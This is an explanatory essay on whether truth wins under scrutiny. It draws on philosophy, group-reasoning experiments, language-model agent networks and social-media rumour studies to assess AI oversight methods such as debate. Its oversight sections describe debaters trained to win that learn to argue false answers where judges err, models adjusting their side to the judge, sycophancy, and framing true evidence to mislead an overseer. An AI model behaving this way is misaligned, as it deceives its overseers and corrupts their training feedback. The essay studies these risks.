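# Do true claims beat false ones? The evidence and what it means for AI oversight

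## The claim that truth wins under scrutiny, and how to test it

The idea that truth beats falsehood when people examine both is one of the oldest arguments for free speech. Courts, scientific journals and debating chambers all rely on some version of it. AI researchers now rely on it too, because they need ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors do. Some would have two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Others collect ratings from crowds, or let traders bet on which claims will turn out true. These methods work only if true claims have some advantage over false ones, and whether they do is an empirical question.

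### From Milton to the marketplace of ideas

In 1644, English law required a licenser to approve a book before it could be printed. The poet John Milton's pamphlet against the practice, *Areopagitica*, argued that censors insult truth by doubting its strength: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" The surrounding lines contain images of combat but no examples. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is far more guarded. Mill thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that isn't self-evident, and that human opinion is tolerably sound only because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of those "pleasant falsehoods" that history refutes, noting that rulers put down the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. But he thought that even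 if authorities suppress a true opinion many times, people will usually rediscover it over the ages until it reappears at a time when it can survive.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, a US Supreme Court justice, gave the economic version of the claim in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). He wrote that the best test of an idea's truth is whether it can "get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Read literally, this makes winning the test of truth, so no one could ask whether truth wins. Checking the claim requires a correct answer established independently, which researchers call the ground truth.

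Few scholars now believe that open debate inevitably leads to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* doubts that even Mill believed this, and interprets him as claiming that open discussion is better at finding truth than an arbiter who suppresses whatever seems false to them. That could be correct even if false claims beat true ones quite often.

In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox used economics to examine the thesis that people will hold more true beliefs when market forces alone regulate speech. They concluded that it fails. One problem is that competitive markets are good at supplying what buyers want, and people who buy speech may want amusement or reassurance rather than truth. Buyers also have trouble judging whether speech is true. Unlike someone who buys a bad chair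 and finds out by sitting on it, someone who receives a false message may never be able to tell.

Economists have one result that favours truth, called unravelling, in which sellers disclose the quality of their goods because buyers assume the worst of anyone who keeps quiet. But Goldman and Cox point out that unravelling needs both a penalty for lying and buyers who can verify what sellers disclose. Both conditions matter for AI oversight, where people hold a contest only because the judge can't verify the claims.

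In the baseline version of the formal model in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), debaters accept only valid arguments, and each exchange brings them closer to the truth. The paper then adds a probability, α, that a debater accepts an invalid argument. When α is above zero, further argument can lead the pair away from the truth, and less argumentative strategies do better in long debates. So more scrutiny helps only if the people doing it are good enough at spotting invalid arguments.

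### Four things that "winning" can mean

Mill wrote about whether truth survives over centuries, and Holmes about whether people accept it. Modern studies also differ in what they count as winning, and results for one measure do not apply to another.

Some researchers measure how far a claim spreads by counting the people who repeat or repost it. People may share a claim because it is funny or frightening, so a large number of shares is weak evidence of belief. Claims that nearly everyone believes, such as the multiplication table, may also be shared very little.

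Belief has to be measured by asking people, ideally before and after they hear the arguments. A claim that many people believe today may still not last. Its survival depends on whether anyone rechecks it and, if it is wrong, whether the correction reaches the people who learned it. Goldman and Cox cite work on physics journals in which printed notices of error did little to stop the original mistake from spreading. The rediscovery of truths that Mill described also affects which claims last, but it is too slow to help a supervisor who must accept or reject an answer the same afternoon.

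AI oversight mostly needs a fourth kind of victory, in which a judge chooses the claim. In this literature, a judge is the person or model that decides which claim or answer to accept. What a judge chooses can differ from what the judge believes. Jurors may vote to "send a message", as Goldman and Cox note, or refuse to apply a law they dislike. Under the criminal standard of proof, a juror who thinks the defendant is only probably guilty should acquit. A judge can also make the right choice and still be misled. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debater can lead an overseer to verify a true proposition while framing the truthful evidence so that the overseer draws a conclusion the debater chose.

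If false rumours spread faster than true ones on a social network, that does not show that an attentive judge who sees both sides' arguments would pick the false claim. The people sharing the rumours were not trying to decide which were true. Similarly, a judge's success in picking the true claim would give little reason to expect the truth to spread.

### The truth advantage, and what can distort it

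For any of the four kinds of victory, the truth advantage is the chance of winning with a true claim minus the chance of winning with a false one, other things equal:

$$A = P(\text{win} \mid \text{true claim}) - P(\text{win} \mid \text{false claim})$$

When a judge must pick one of two answers and exactly one is correct, the true side wins with probability *a*, the probability that the judge is right. The false side wins with probability 1 − *a*, so the formula reduces to *A* = 2*a* − 1. The true side's advantage is 30 percentage points if the judge is right 65% of the time, zero if the judge flips a coin, and negative if the judge is right less than half the time.

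Testing whether truth wins, other things equal, is hard because a skilled advocate for a false answer may beat a clumsy advocate for the true one, and some answers are easier to defend. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses standard controls for these differences. It compares two debaters' persuasiveness by having each argue both answers and averaging the results. It measures the judge's accuracy by pitting a debater against an identical copy of itself, which removes any difference in skill.

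The judge's prior knowledge can also distort the result. If judges already knew the answer, their accuracy after a debate doesn't show that the debate helped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore requires experimenters to measure the judge's belief before the debate. This applies to AI judges too, since the test questions may have been in a model's training data.

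Most experiments assign one debater the wrong answer and treat its arguments as lies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, object that lying requires the speaker to believe the claim is false. A debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. If truth wins partly because liars argue badly, its advantage will shrink when a debater is sincerely mistaken.

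Discernment, a related measure that is easy to confuse with the truth advantage, is how much more accurate people rate true claims than false ones. If readers give true headlines an average accuracy rating of 70 out of 100 and false headlines 50, their discernment is 20 points. This measures how readers judge accuracy when asked, not what they would share, remember or vote for. A reader who gives a false headline a low rating and then forwards it as a joke has shown discernment but still helped the false claim spread. A rating task also need not involve any contest, since readers can score headlines one at a time with nobody arguing for or against them.

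### What oversight methods need from truth

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. Once a model can do things its supervisors cannot follow, they may approve of wrong answers, and training will then reward those answers. A scalable method would let supervisors keep giving accurate rewards without redoing the model's work.

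In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and training rewards the winner. The premise, as Carro and colleagues state it, is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best way to win is to defend the correct answer, and the judge needs to be able to follow the exchange but not to solve the problem alone. If it is false, the same training produces systems that are skilled at arguing for false answers.

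Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. The comparison shows what the opponent contributes. Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds a baseline in which the judge sees the proposed answer but no arguments. Without this baseline, an experiment could show that debate beats consultancy but miss the possibility that judges do best without any arguments.

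Crowd evaluation replaces the single judge with many raters. Their ratings may decide which corrections appear under a social media post, as in X's Community Notes, or train a reward model, which then scores another model's answers during that model's training. Both uses depend on accurate statements getting better ratings than inaccurate ones from people who mostly lack the time to check. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate.

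In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if a claim proves correct, and observers read the price as a probability. True claims have an advantage because a later event or ruling, called the resolution, decides who is paid. But a trader who expects a mistaken ruling can make money by betting on it. AEI, an American think tank, describes a similar incentive in ordinary finance, where firms such as Hindenburg Research investigated companies for fraud and took positions that paid off when the facts became public. AEI also warns that such incentives face serious obstacles in politics.

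### Why a good average is not enough

A debate format can favor truth on average and still favor the false answer on some questions. Suppose truth has a 30-point advantage on 80% of questions and a 20-point disadvantage on the other 20%, perhaps because the correct answer is counterintuitive or the false one rests on an error that is hard to find. Researchers who looked only at the average would find a 20-point truth advantage (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20), and the format would seem to pass.

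| | 80% of questions | 20% of questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True side wins | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| False side wins | 35% | 60% | 40% |
| Truth advantage | +30 points | −20 points | +20 points |
| Wins for a system that picks the stronger side | 65% | 60% | 64% |

Now train a system to win and let it choose which side to argue. If it always defends the truth, it wins 60% of its debates. If it defends the truth on the first group of questions and the falsehood on the second, it wins 64%. Training pushes towards the second policy, and the system needs no wish to deceive anyone to get there. It only has to pick up, from its record of wins and losses, some signs of which questions are which. (If it could find no such signs, honesty throughout would be its best policy, because 60% beats the 40% that constant lying would earn.)

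The trained system then gives false answers to one question in five. These errors are unusually hard to catch because they occur on the questions the judge tends to get wrong. Rerunning those debates before the same judge would confirm the false answer 60% of the time. The average gives little warning of the problem, since it would stay above zero until such questions made up 60% of the total.

Some evidence suggests that models choose sides with the audience in mind. Carro and colleagues first recorded where four language models stood on 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. They then told each model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view, and asked which side it would like to defend. The models tended to take the judge's side. This may have been a poor choice, because the actual judge had instructions to stay objective and the models were more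 persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The questions had no correct answers, so no model was defending a falsehood. But the models adjusted to the judge even though the experiment hadn't trained them to win debates.

Buhl and colleagues' plan for debate includes the stricter requirement that, when both debaters play as well as they can, no dishonest answer earns a higher reward than an honest one. In the worked example, every question in the 20% breaks that rule. Their plan tolerates some errors if the system works where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before retraining corrects it. They have in mind an AI research assistant, with the copy that runs experiments confined to an offline data centre that its operators regularly reset. An average over many actions is the wrong measure where one bad action could be disastrous.

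It therefore matters a great deal which questions fall into the bad group. *On Liberty* suggests that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, while on any subject where opinions can differ, the truth depends on weighing conflicting reasons. If Mill was right, truth should do best where the person who has the answer can prove it to everyone else.

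## Small groups solving problems with a provable answer

Psychologists have studied this case since the 1930s by giving the same puzzles to people working alone and to small groups. In one puzzle from an experiment by Shaw (1932), three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a boat that holds three. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there too. Three of the 21 students who worked alone solved it (14%), compared with three of the five groups of four (60%).

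Shaw attributed the groups' advantage to discussion. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) pointed out that the more people work on a puzzle, the more likely it is that at least one of them can solve it, and calculated how much of the gap between groups and individuals this would explain.

### One solver or two

Suppose each person solves a problem with probability *p*, independently of the others. A group of *n* people contains no solver with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so if one solver is enough, the group succeeds with probability

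$$P_{\text{group}} = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For Shaw's river puzzle, the formula predicts that 46% of groups will succeed. Three of the five groups (60%) did, but with so few groups the difference could easily be luck. Lorge and Solomon could reject the formula for only one of Shaw's three puzzles, which nobody solved alone and three groups solved together. They suggested that groups may also pool partial solutions, with one member solving the first stage and another the second. Their two-stage model came close to Shaw's results, but they had to guess how many people could solve each stage and chose numbers that fit.

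Psychologists now call the one-solver rule "truth wins". Lorge and Solomon meant it as a baseline that leaves persuasion out, but it assumes that a member who solves the problem always persuades the others, even when the other three members of a group disagree. A group that matches the formula therefore adopts the correct answer whenever a member finds it.

A more demanding rule, "truth-supported wins", says that a correct member needs an ally, so the group succeeds only if at least two members have the answer. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 5, the two rules give very different results:

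$$\text{truth wins: } 1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

$$\text{truth-supported wins: } 1 - 0.9^5 - 5(0.1)(0.9^4) \approx 0.08$$

A majority vote would succeed less than 1% of the time. Groups with exactly one solver account for the whole gap between 41% and 8%. According to *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, groups follow the truth-wins rule on insight puzzles, where the answer is obvious once seen. On most other tasks with a correct answer, the lone solver needs support.

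### What makes an answer demonstrable

Laughlin and Ellis (1986) explained the difference by demonstrability, the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right. They gave four conditions for it:

1. The members agree on a system of concepts for solving the problem, such as arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve it within that system.
3. Members who can't solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes one.
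4. A member who can solve it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others why the solution is right.

Mathematics meets these conditions best, and a proof that a computer can check is the extreme case. But a demonstration need not be mathematical. The University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) gives the example of the 14-person team that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman brought a piece of rubber from the booster rockets' seals to a meeting, squeezed it with a clamp and put it in ice water. It stayed squashed for a while, so everyone could see that the seals would fail in the cold. Recognising the fault took none of the expertise needed to discover it. AI debate also relies on answers being easier to recognise than to find.

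### The Wason selection task

Psychologists often test how people reason alone with a card puzzle called the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test this rule: "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other."

Most people pick the A, often together with the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it. Few people think of the 7 on their own, but almost anyone can follow the reason for choosing it.

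Moshman and Geil (1998) had people work on the task alone or discuss it in small groups. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) summarises the results: 10–20% of people gave the right answer individually, and 70–80% did after discussion. At those individual rates, the truth-wins formula predicts 41–67% for groups of five, so some groups probably worked out an answer that no member had at the start. Moshman and Geil attributed the improvement to joint reasoning rather than imitation or pressure to agree. Later studies found smaller but large gains, from 9% to 50% in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) and from 20% to 63% in Mercier and colleagues (2016).

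### Arguments or confidence

If people who have solved a puzzle are surer of themselves, a group might choose the right answer just by following whoever sounds most certain. That would be worrying for oversight, because a system trained to win arguments could learn to sound certain about anything.

Trouche and colleagues tested this explanation with other puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but people tend to say 10. Forty-two students in Paris worked through three such puzzles. After answering each one, they read a printed argument about it by an earlier participant, without words like "obviously" or "I guess" that signal confidence. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one in 40 cases and switched to it in 18. None of the 35 arguments for a wrong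 answer led a student to abandon a right one.

That comparison is lopsided, because the people who resisted the bad arguments had already solved the puzzle. Another experiment comes closer to the position of a judge who hears both sides. It used this problem: Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say it can't be determined. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

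Everyone in this experiment read one argument for each answer. Of the 55 people in the analysis, five had the right answer beforehand and 26 had it afterwards. The arguments helped a lot, but as judges these people would still have picked the wrong answer slightly more often than the right one (53% to 47%). More than half of those who started with the wrong answer kept it after this single exchange.

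The content of the argument persuaded people. When the researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, "cannot be determined" became the correct answer and the argument for "yes" became invalid. That argument then persuaded only one of 26 people. How confident people were made little difference to whether they changed their minds. In a larger run with 166 people who had the usual wrong answer, 42% of the more confident half switched after reading the argument for the right one, compared with 36% of the less confident half.

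Discussion worked much better than a single argument. When students in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, tackled the Linda problem alone and then in groups of three to five, their success rate rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups with at least one solver reached the right answer, including five in which a lone solver faced unanimous opposition. In four of the 11, the most confident member had initially been wrong. These 11 exclude one group that rejected a solver's answer because widowers and people in civil unions may be neither "married" nor "not married". Its members had not met Laughlin and Ellis's first requirement, agreement on the concepts.

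Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found the same pattern in larger groups. A correct but counterintuitive answer spread when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

In all these studies the participants had no reason to defend an answer they knew was wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion helps most when group members disagree but have common incentives. A debater whose reward depends on winning does not share the judge's incentives.

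### How groups lose the right answer

Even on an arithmetic problem, a lone solver doesn't always persuade the group. Trouche and colleagues also gave three problems to groups of French ten-year-olds. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups with a solver got the answer right. On the third, about the result of buying and selling stamps, only eight of the 13 groups with a solver did. Confident children often persuaded the others to accept the tempting wrong answer, even though the solvers had sound reasons for the right one.

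Adults can make the same mistake. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy mathematics problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted the right answer. When the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs adopted the wrong one. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who were alone in having the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it. Trouche and colleagues reply that the test was multiple-choice, so some of those people may have guessed, and someone who guessed can't show the others why the answer is right. This is a fair defence of the claim that good arguments win, but a group can't use an argument that a member is too timid to make, and an outsider can't tell a hesitant solver from a lucky guesser.

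A shared error is harder to fix, because the group may contain no one who can solve the problem. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave children a physics problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from the speed of rotation, and discussion made their answers worse. The children lacked the concept they needed, and Trouche and colleagues suggest that the arguments for the wrong answer may have been more sensible than those for the right one. More debate won't help a judge in the same position as these children.

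Groups also do worse as the answer becomes harder to prove. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working separately to infer a hidden rule from examples. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at avoiding implausible hypotheses, but only the second best at finding correct ones. A member can refute a wrong rule with one counterexample, but the right rule is harder to prove because other rules may also fit every example seen so far.

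On general questions, even a correct majority can lose. Collins's *Group deliberation* describes an experiment by Thorndike (1938) in which groups chose the right answer 79% of the time when most members already knew it. Under a truth-wins rule, that figure would be 100%. For questions of perception or general knowledge, Koriat (2012) reproduced the outcome of a discussion by adding up the members' initial answers, weighted by confidence. This calculation leaves out the members' arguments, so the arguments probably contributed little.

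Sometimes no member has the answer but the group has all the facts it needs. Stasser and Titus (1985) designed what psychologists call a hidden profile to study this. For example, a committee of four might have to choose between two candidates. Everyone knows the same three facts favouring candidate B. Four equally weighty facts favour candidate A, but each member knows a different one. Every member therefore sees a 3–1 case for B, although the full evidence favours A by 4–3. Groups in such experiments tend to choose B.

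The truth-wins formula accounts for part of this failure. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. When a member does mention a fact that only they know, nobody else can confirm it. *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion* (1996) examined this lack of confirmation by letting some four-person groups get written summaries of the facts while they talked. Members' acceptance of an unfamiliar fact depended partly on whether this proof was available, but the effect varied with how familiar the topic was.

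### Networks of language models

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment with language models, using 6,400 communities of 32 agents to answer competition mathematics questions with two options each. In every round, each agent sent its neighbours an answer with one supporting reason, read their messages and answered again. After eight rounds, more communities had switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong, for all four models tested. El and colleagues fitted an equation from the physics of magnets to the results and concluded that neighbours with the correct answer had more influence on an agent than neighbours with the wrong one.

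In September 2026, Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, reanalysed the logs and found no clear sign of that extra pull. Suppose an agent reads *k* messages, of which *l* argue for the correct answer. In outline, the analysis estimates the probability *P* that its next answer is correct from

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = c + \theta s + b_T\, l - b_F\,(k - l)$$

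Here *c* is the agent's own leaning towards the correct answer, and *s* is 1 if its current answer is correct and 0 if not. The per-message truth weight is *b*_T divided by *b*_F, which is the influence of one correct message relative to one wrong message. A weight of 1 means the two have equal influence, while at 1.2, five correct messages would balance six wrong ones.

| Model | Truth weight | 95% interval | Ratio from El and colleagues' equation |
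|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.06 | 0.996–1.11 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3n | 1.18 | 0.73–1.63 | 1.71 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.90 | 0.76–1.04 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.97–1.32 | 1.38 |

Every interval includes 1, so the data do not show that true messages moved any of the models more than false ones, but they don't rule it out either. The interval for GPT-4o-mini allows an advantage of at most about 11%, while the one for Gemma is too wide to be informative. Fukushima instead attributes the tilt towards truth to the agents' own leanings. A community can improve because its members already tend to favour the right answer, even if true messages are no more persuasive than false ones.

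This setting was poorly suited to demonstrating that an answer is correct, though, because the agents made snap judgements and could give only one reason per message. They were more like people showing each other their answers than people working through the Linda problem.

Fukushima also ran new communities in which 32 copies of Llama 3.1 8B discussed four false claims about climate, this time with assigned starting opinions. Even when 24 of the 32 agents began on the correct side, that side won only 28–45% of the time, depending on how many messages each agent read.

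The model was biased towards affirming claims, whether they were true or false. In separate tests on single agents, a message affirming a claim carried 1.44 times the weight of a message denying it. Fukushima then reworded the four false claims to say the opposite, which made them true. The communities again moved towards affirming, and 98–100% of agents finished on the correct side, compared with 0–43% for the original wording. Testing only the reworded claims would therefore have made it look as if true claims beat false ones.

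The bias varied between models. Communities of Qwen3 8B did not consistently favour affirmation, and they rejected one true claim whenever fewer than 62.5% of the agents initially accepted it. Fukushima tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B only as a single agent, and found that affirming messages had 1.03 times the weight of denying ones, which was not distinguishable from equal weight.

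## True and false rumours on social media

People on a social network can repeat a claim without giving any reason for it, so a rumour can spread without the demonstration that helps groups solve puzzles. Researchers can study rumours on a large scale because platforms keep records of what millions of people choose to repeat or ignore. These records measure how far a claim spreads, not whether people believe it.

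### The Twitter study

The best-known evidence that false claims beat true ones is in *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). They had access to the full archive of Twitter (now X) and searched tweets posted from 2006 to the end of 2016. They relied on six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, to judge which rumours were true. When two of these organisations checked the same rumour, they agreed 95–98% of the time.

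To find rumours on Twitter, the researchers looked for replies that linked to a fact-check and traced each reply to the post it answered. They then searched for other posts with the same link, picture or text. Each of these posts starts a cascade, an unbroken chain of reposts from a single origin. If ten people post the same rumour independently and nobody reposts it, the rumour has ten cascades of one user each. The final dataset contained about 126,000 cascades from 2,448 rumours, which about 3 million people spread in more than 4.5 million posts.

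Vosoughi and colleagues measured each cascade in four ways. Its size is the number of users who posted or reposted the claim, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of reposts. Its maximum breadth is the largest number of users at the same distance from the original post. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of users in the cascade:

$$v = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{ij}$$

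Here *n* is the number of users and *d*_ij is the number of reposting steps between users *i* and *j*. Suppose four people repost a claim, giving a cascade of size five, counting the original poster. If all four repost the original directly, the cascade has a depth of 1, a breadth of 4 and a structural virality of 1.6. If each person reposts the one before, the depth is 4, the breadth is 1 and the structural virality is 2.0.

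False rumours came out ahead on all four measures. True ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten. The paper's supplement gives the counts behind these results, from which the averages and percentages below follow. (It also lists 259 rumours that were partly true or undetermined.)

| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours | 1,699 | 490 |
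| Cascades | 82,605 | 24,409 |
| Cascades per rumour | 49 | 50 |
| Posts that nobody reposted | 61% | 75% |
| Average users per cascade | 43 | 8 |
| Largest cascade (users) | 46,895 | 1,649 |
| Greatest depth | 24 | 12 |

People independently posted the average true rumour about as often as the average false one, but false rumours spread further because other users reposted them more. Most posts of either kind got few or no reposts. The large difference in the average number of reposts comes from a small number of posts of false rumours that were reposted very widely.

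There are also fewer independent cases than cascades, because 50 cascades of one rumour are not 50 separate tests of whether truth spreads. The researchers allowed for this by grouping each rumour's cascades when they calculated their margins of error. The gap in average size (on a logarithmic scale) is then about 2.4 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck but is not overwhelming evidence.

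The accounts that spread false rumours tended to have fewer followers, so larger audiences don't explain the result. Vosoughi and colleagues also ran a regression that held constant the original poster's followers, accounts followed, activity, account age and verified status. They found that the odds of a repost were 1.71 times as high for false posts as for true and mixed ones, which is the basis for their statement that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted. The two figures are nearly equivalent only when reposts are rare. A 1% chance would become 1.7%, but a 50% chance would become only 63%. Verified status made a bigger difference than falsehood, multiplying the odds by about 4.2.

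### Novelty and bots

The researchers suspected that people repost false rumours because they are new. To test this, they sampled some 25,000 posts that had appeared in the feeds of about 4,800 users in the 60 days before those users reposted a rumour. They used a statistical model to describe each post as a mixture of 200 topics, then measured how much each rumour's mixture differed from that of the user's feed. The difference was larger for false rumours than for true ones on all three measures they used. Replies to false rumours also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

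This fits the novelty explanation but doesn't establish it, as the researchers acknowledge. Everyone in the test had reposted a rumour, so the test can't show whether they would have ignored a less novel one. The measure also captures unfamiliar topics better than unfamiliar claims, so a shocking lie about a politician who already appears often in a user's feed might get a low novelty score.

Automated accounts, or bots, were another possible explanation. A detection program scored every account from 0 to 1, and the main analysis left out those scoring 0.5 or more, about 13% of accounts. Including them made cascades larger, but by similar proportions for true and false rumours. Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that humans were responsible for the difference.

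Their stricter checks are less reassuring than this conclusion implies. In the main analysis, the largest gap between the depth distributions of true and false cascades was 13.4 percentage points. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to 0.3, which removed 54% of accounts, the gap shrank to 2.3 points. This suggests that much of the advantage of false rumours came from accounts that behaved at least somewhat like bots. It doesn't show that bots were responsible, because a filter that strict must also have removed many humans.

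### Which true stories get fact-checked

Fact-checkers look at true stories that seem doubtful or important enough to need checking, not routine facts such as football scores. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news across seven social media platforms*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) point out that the true stories that get checked are a highly selective sample of accurate information. The Twitter study therefore compared false rumours with true rumours, not with true news in general.

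Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and collected a second sample. They ran a rumour-detection program on about 3 million English-language posts from 2016 until it had found 300 possible rumours. Three students, working independently, discarded those that weren't rumours or that the fact-checking organisations had already covered. This left 169 rumours with 13,240 cascades. The students researched each rumour on the web, and all three agreed on the verdict for 90% of them. False rumours again spread further, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. The largest false cascade reached 1,565 users, compared with 128 for the largest true one.

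The second sample makes it unlikely that fact-checkers' choices produced the result. It doesn't resolve the broader objection, because the program also searched for rumours, so both samples leave out routine reports that nobody doubts.

### The opposite result on Facebook

Four years earlier, *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) had found that true rumours on Facebook got more shares per upload than false ones. The researchers collected photo posts from July and August 2013 that had a comment linking to Snopes. These formed 16,672 cascades with 62 million shares. Uploads of true rumours averaged 163 shares each, and uploads of false ones averaged 108. On Twitter, by contrast, the average false cascade was about five times the size of the average true one.

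False rumours were still more common on Facebook than true ones, though they got fewer shares per upload. They accounted for 62% of the cascades and true rumours for 9%, a wider gap than in the Snopes catalogue, where 45% of rumours were false and 26% were true.

Friggeri and colleagues warn that their sample is heavily biased towards large cascades, because a widely shared photo has more chances to attract a comment with a Snopes link. They therefore estimated how many small cascades they had missed. A cascade's chance of appearing in the sample follows the truth-wins formula, where *p* is now the chance that any one share attracts such a comment and *n* is the number of photos and shares. For false rumours they estimated *p* at 0.35%, so a cascade of 100 had about a 29% chance of appearing and a cascade of 10,000 was practically certain to appear. The cascades they found averaged about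 3,700 shares, so the figures of 163 and 108 must depend heavily on the estimate of how many small ones they missed.

Facebook pages, which are public accounts with followers, also started a larger share of the true cascades (63%) than of the false ones (49%). Most of the platform's large photo cascades began on pages, so true rumours may have had an advantage unrelated to their content.

Vosoughi and colleagues reply that the Facebook sample was smaller and came too early to capture the rise of false news after 2013. They add that more shares need not mean deeper, broader or faster spread. Their point about timing is fair, but their point about sample size is weaker, since the Facebook study had fewer cascades but many more shares. Later work on their own data also undermines the distinction between cascade size and the other measures.

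### Comparing cascades of the same size

A cascade that reaches many people has to be broad, deep or both. So if false cascades are larger, they will tend to score higher on the other measures too, even if they spread in the same way as true ones. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) controls for size by comparing true and false cascades from the Twitter data that reached the same number of users.

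Once Juul and Ugander had matched the cascades by size, the differences in structure almost vanished. A true story and a false story that had each reached 100 people were impossible to tell apart by how they spread, according to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread*. The method can detect real differences. When Juul and Ugander also applied it to cascades of videos, images, news and petitions, the differences in structure remained.

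They conclude that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in infectiousness, the rate at which the story passes from one person to the next. A small difference in this rate can have a large effect. In the simplest model of contagion, each post or repost leads to *R* further reposts on average. If *R* is below 1, the expected size of a cascade is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

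The Twitter averages of 43 and 8 users correspond to *R* values of about 0.98 and 0.88. In this model, raising *R* by only 11% makes the average cascade five times as large. Real networks are more complicated, because some users have far more followers than others. *R* also isn't comparable with the 70% figure from the regression, because *R* depends on how many people see each post as well as how often they repost it. But the model shows how a large gap in reach can arise without a strong preference for falsehood.

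So a platform can't pick out false stories from the shape of their cascades. Ugander told Stanford News that restraining accounts with many followers, or flagging long chains of reposts, would slow true and false news equally. Ugander preferred measures that make false stories less infectious, such as prompting people to think about accuracy before they share.

### Engagement with good and bad sources

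Mosleh and colleagues avoided the problem of fact-checked samples by starting from all links to news sites. They collected nearly 11 million posts, most of them from January 2024, on seven platforms: X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They gave each link the quality rating of the website it led to, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the assessments of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They measured engagement as likes plus reposts.

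The researchers compared each user's posts with other posts by the same user. Comparing different users could have been misleading, because people who link to low-quality sites may also have more followers or write catchier posts. On all seven platforms, a user's posts got more engagement on average when they linked to lower-quality sites. Posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than posts linking to the highest-quality ones.

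But users posted many more links to high-quality news, and those links received much more engagement in total. If a network carried ten high-quality links for every low-quality one, and each low-quality link got 7% more engagement, the high-quality links would still receive over nine times as much engagement overall. The 7% is an advantage per post, so it is a poor guide to what the average user sees.

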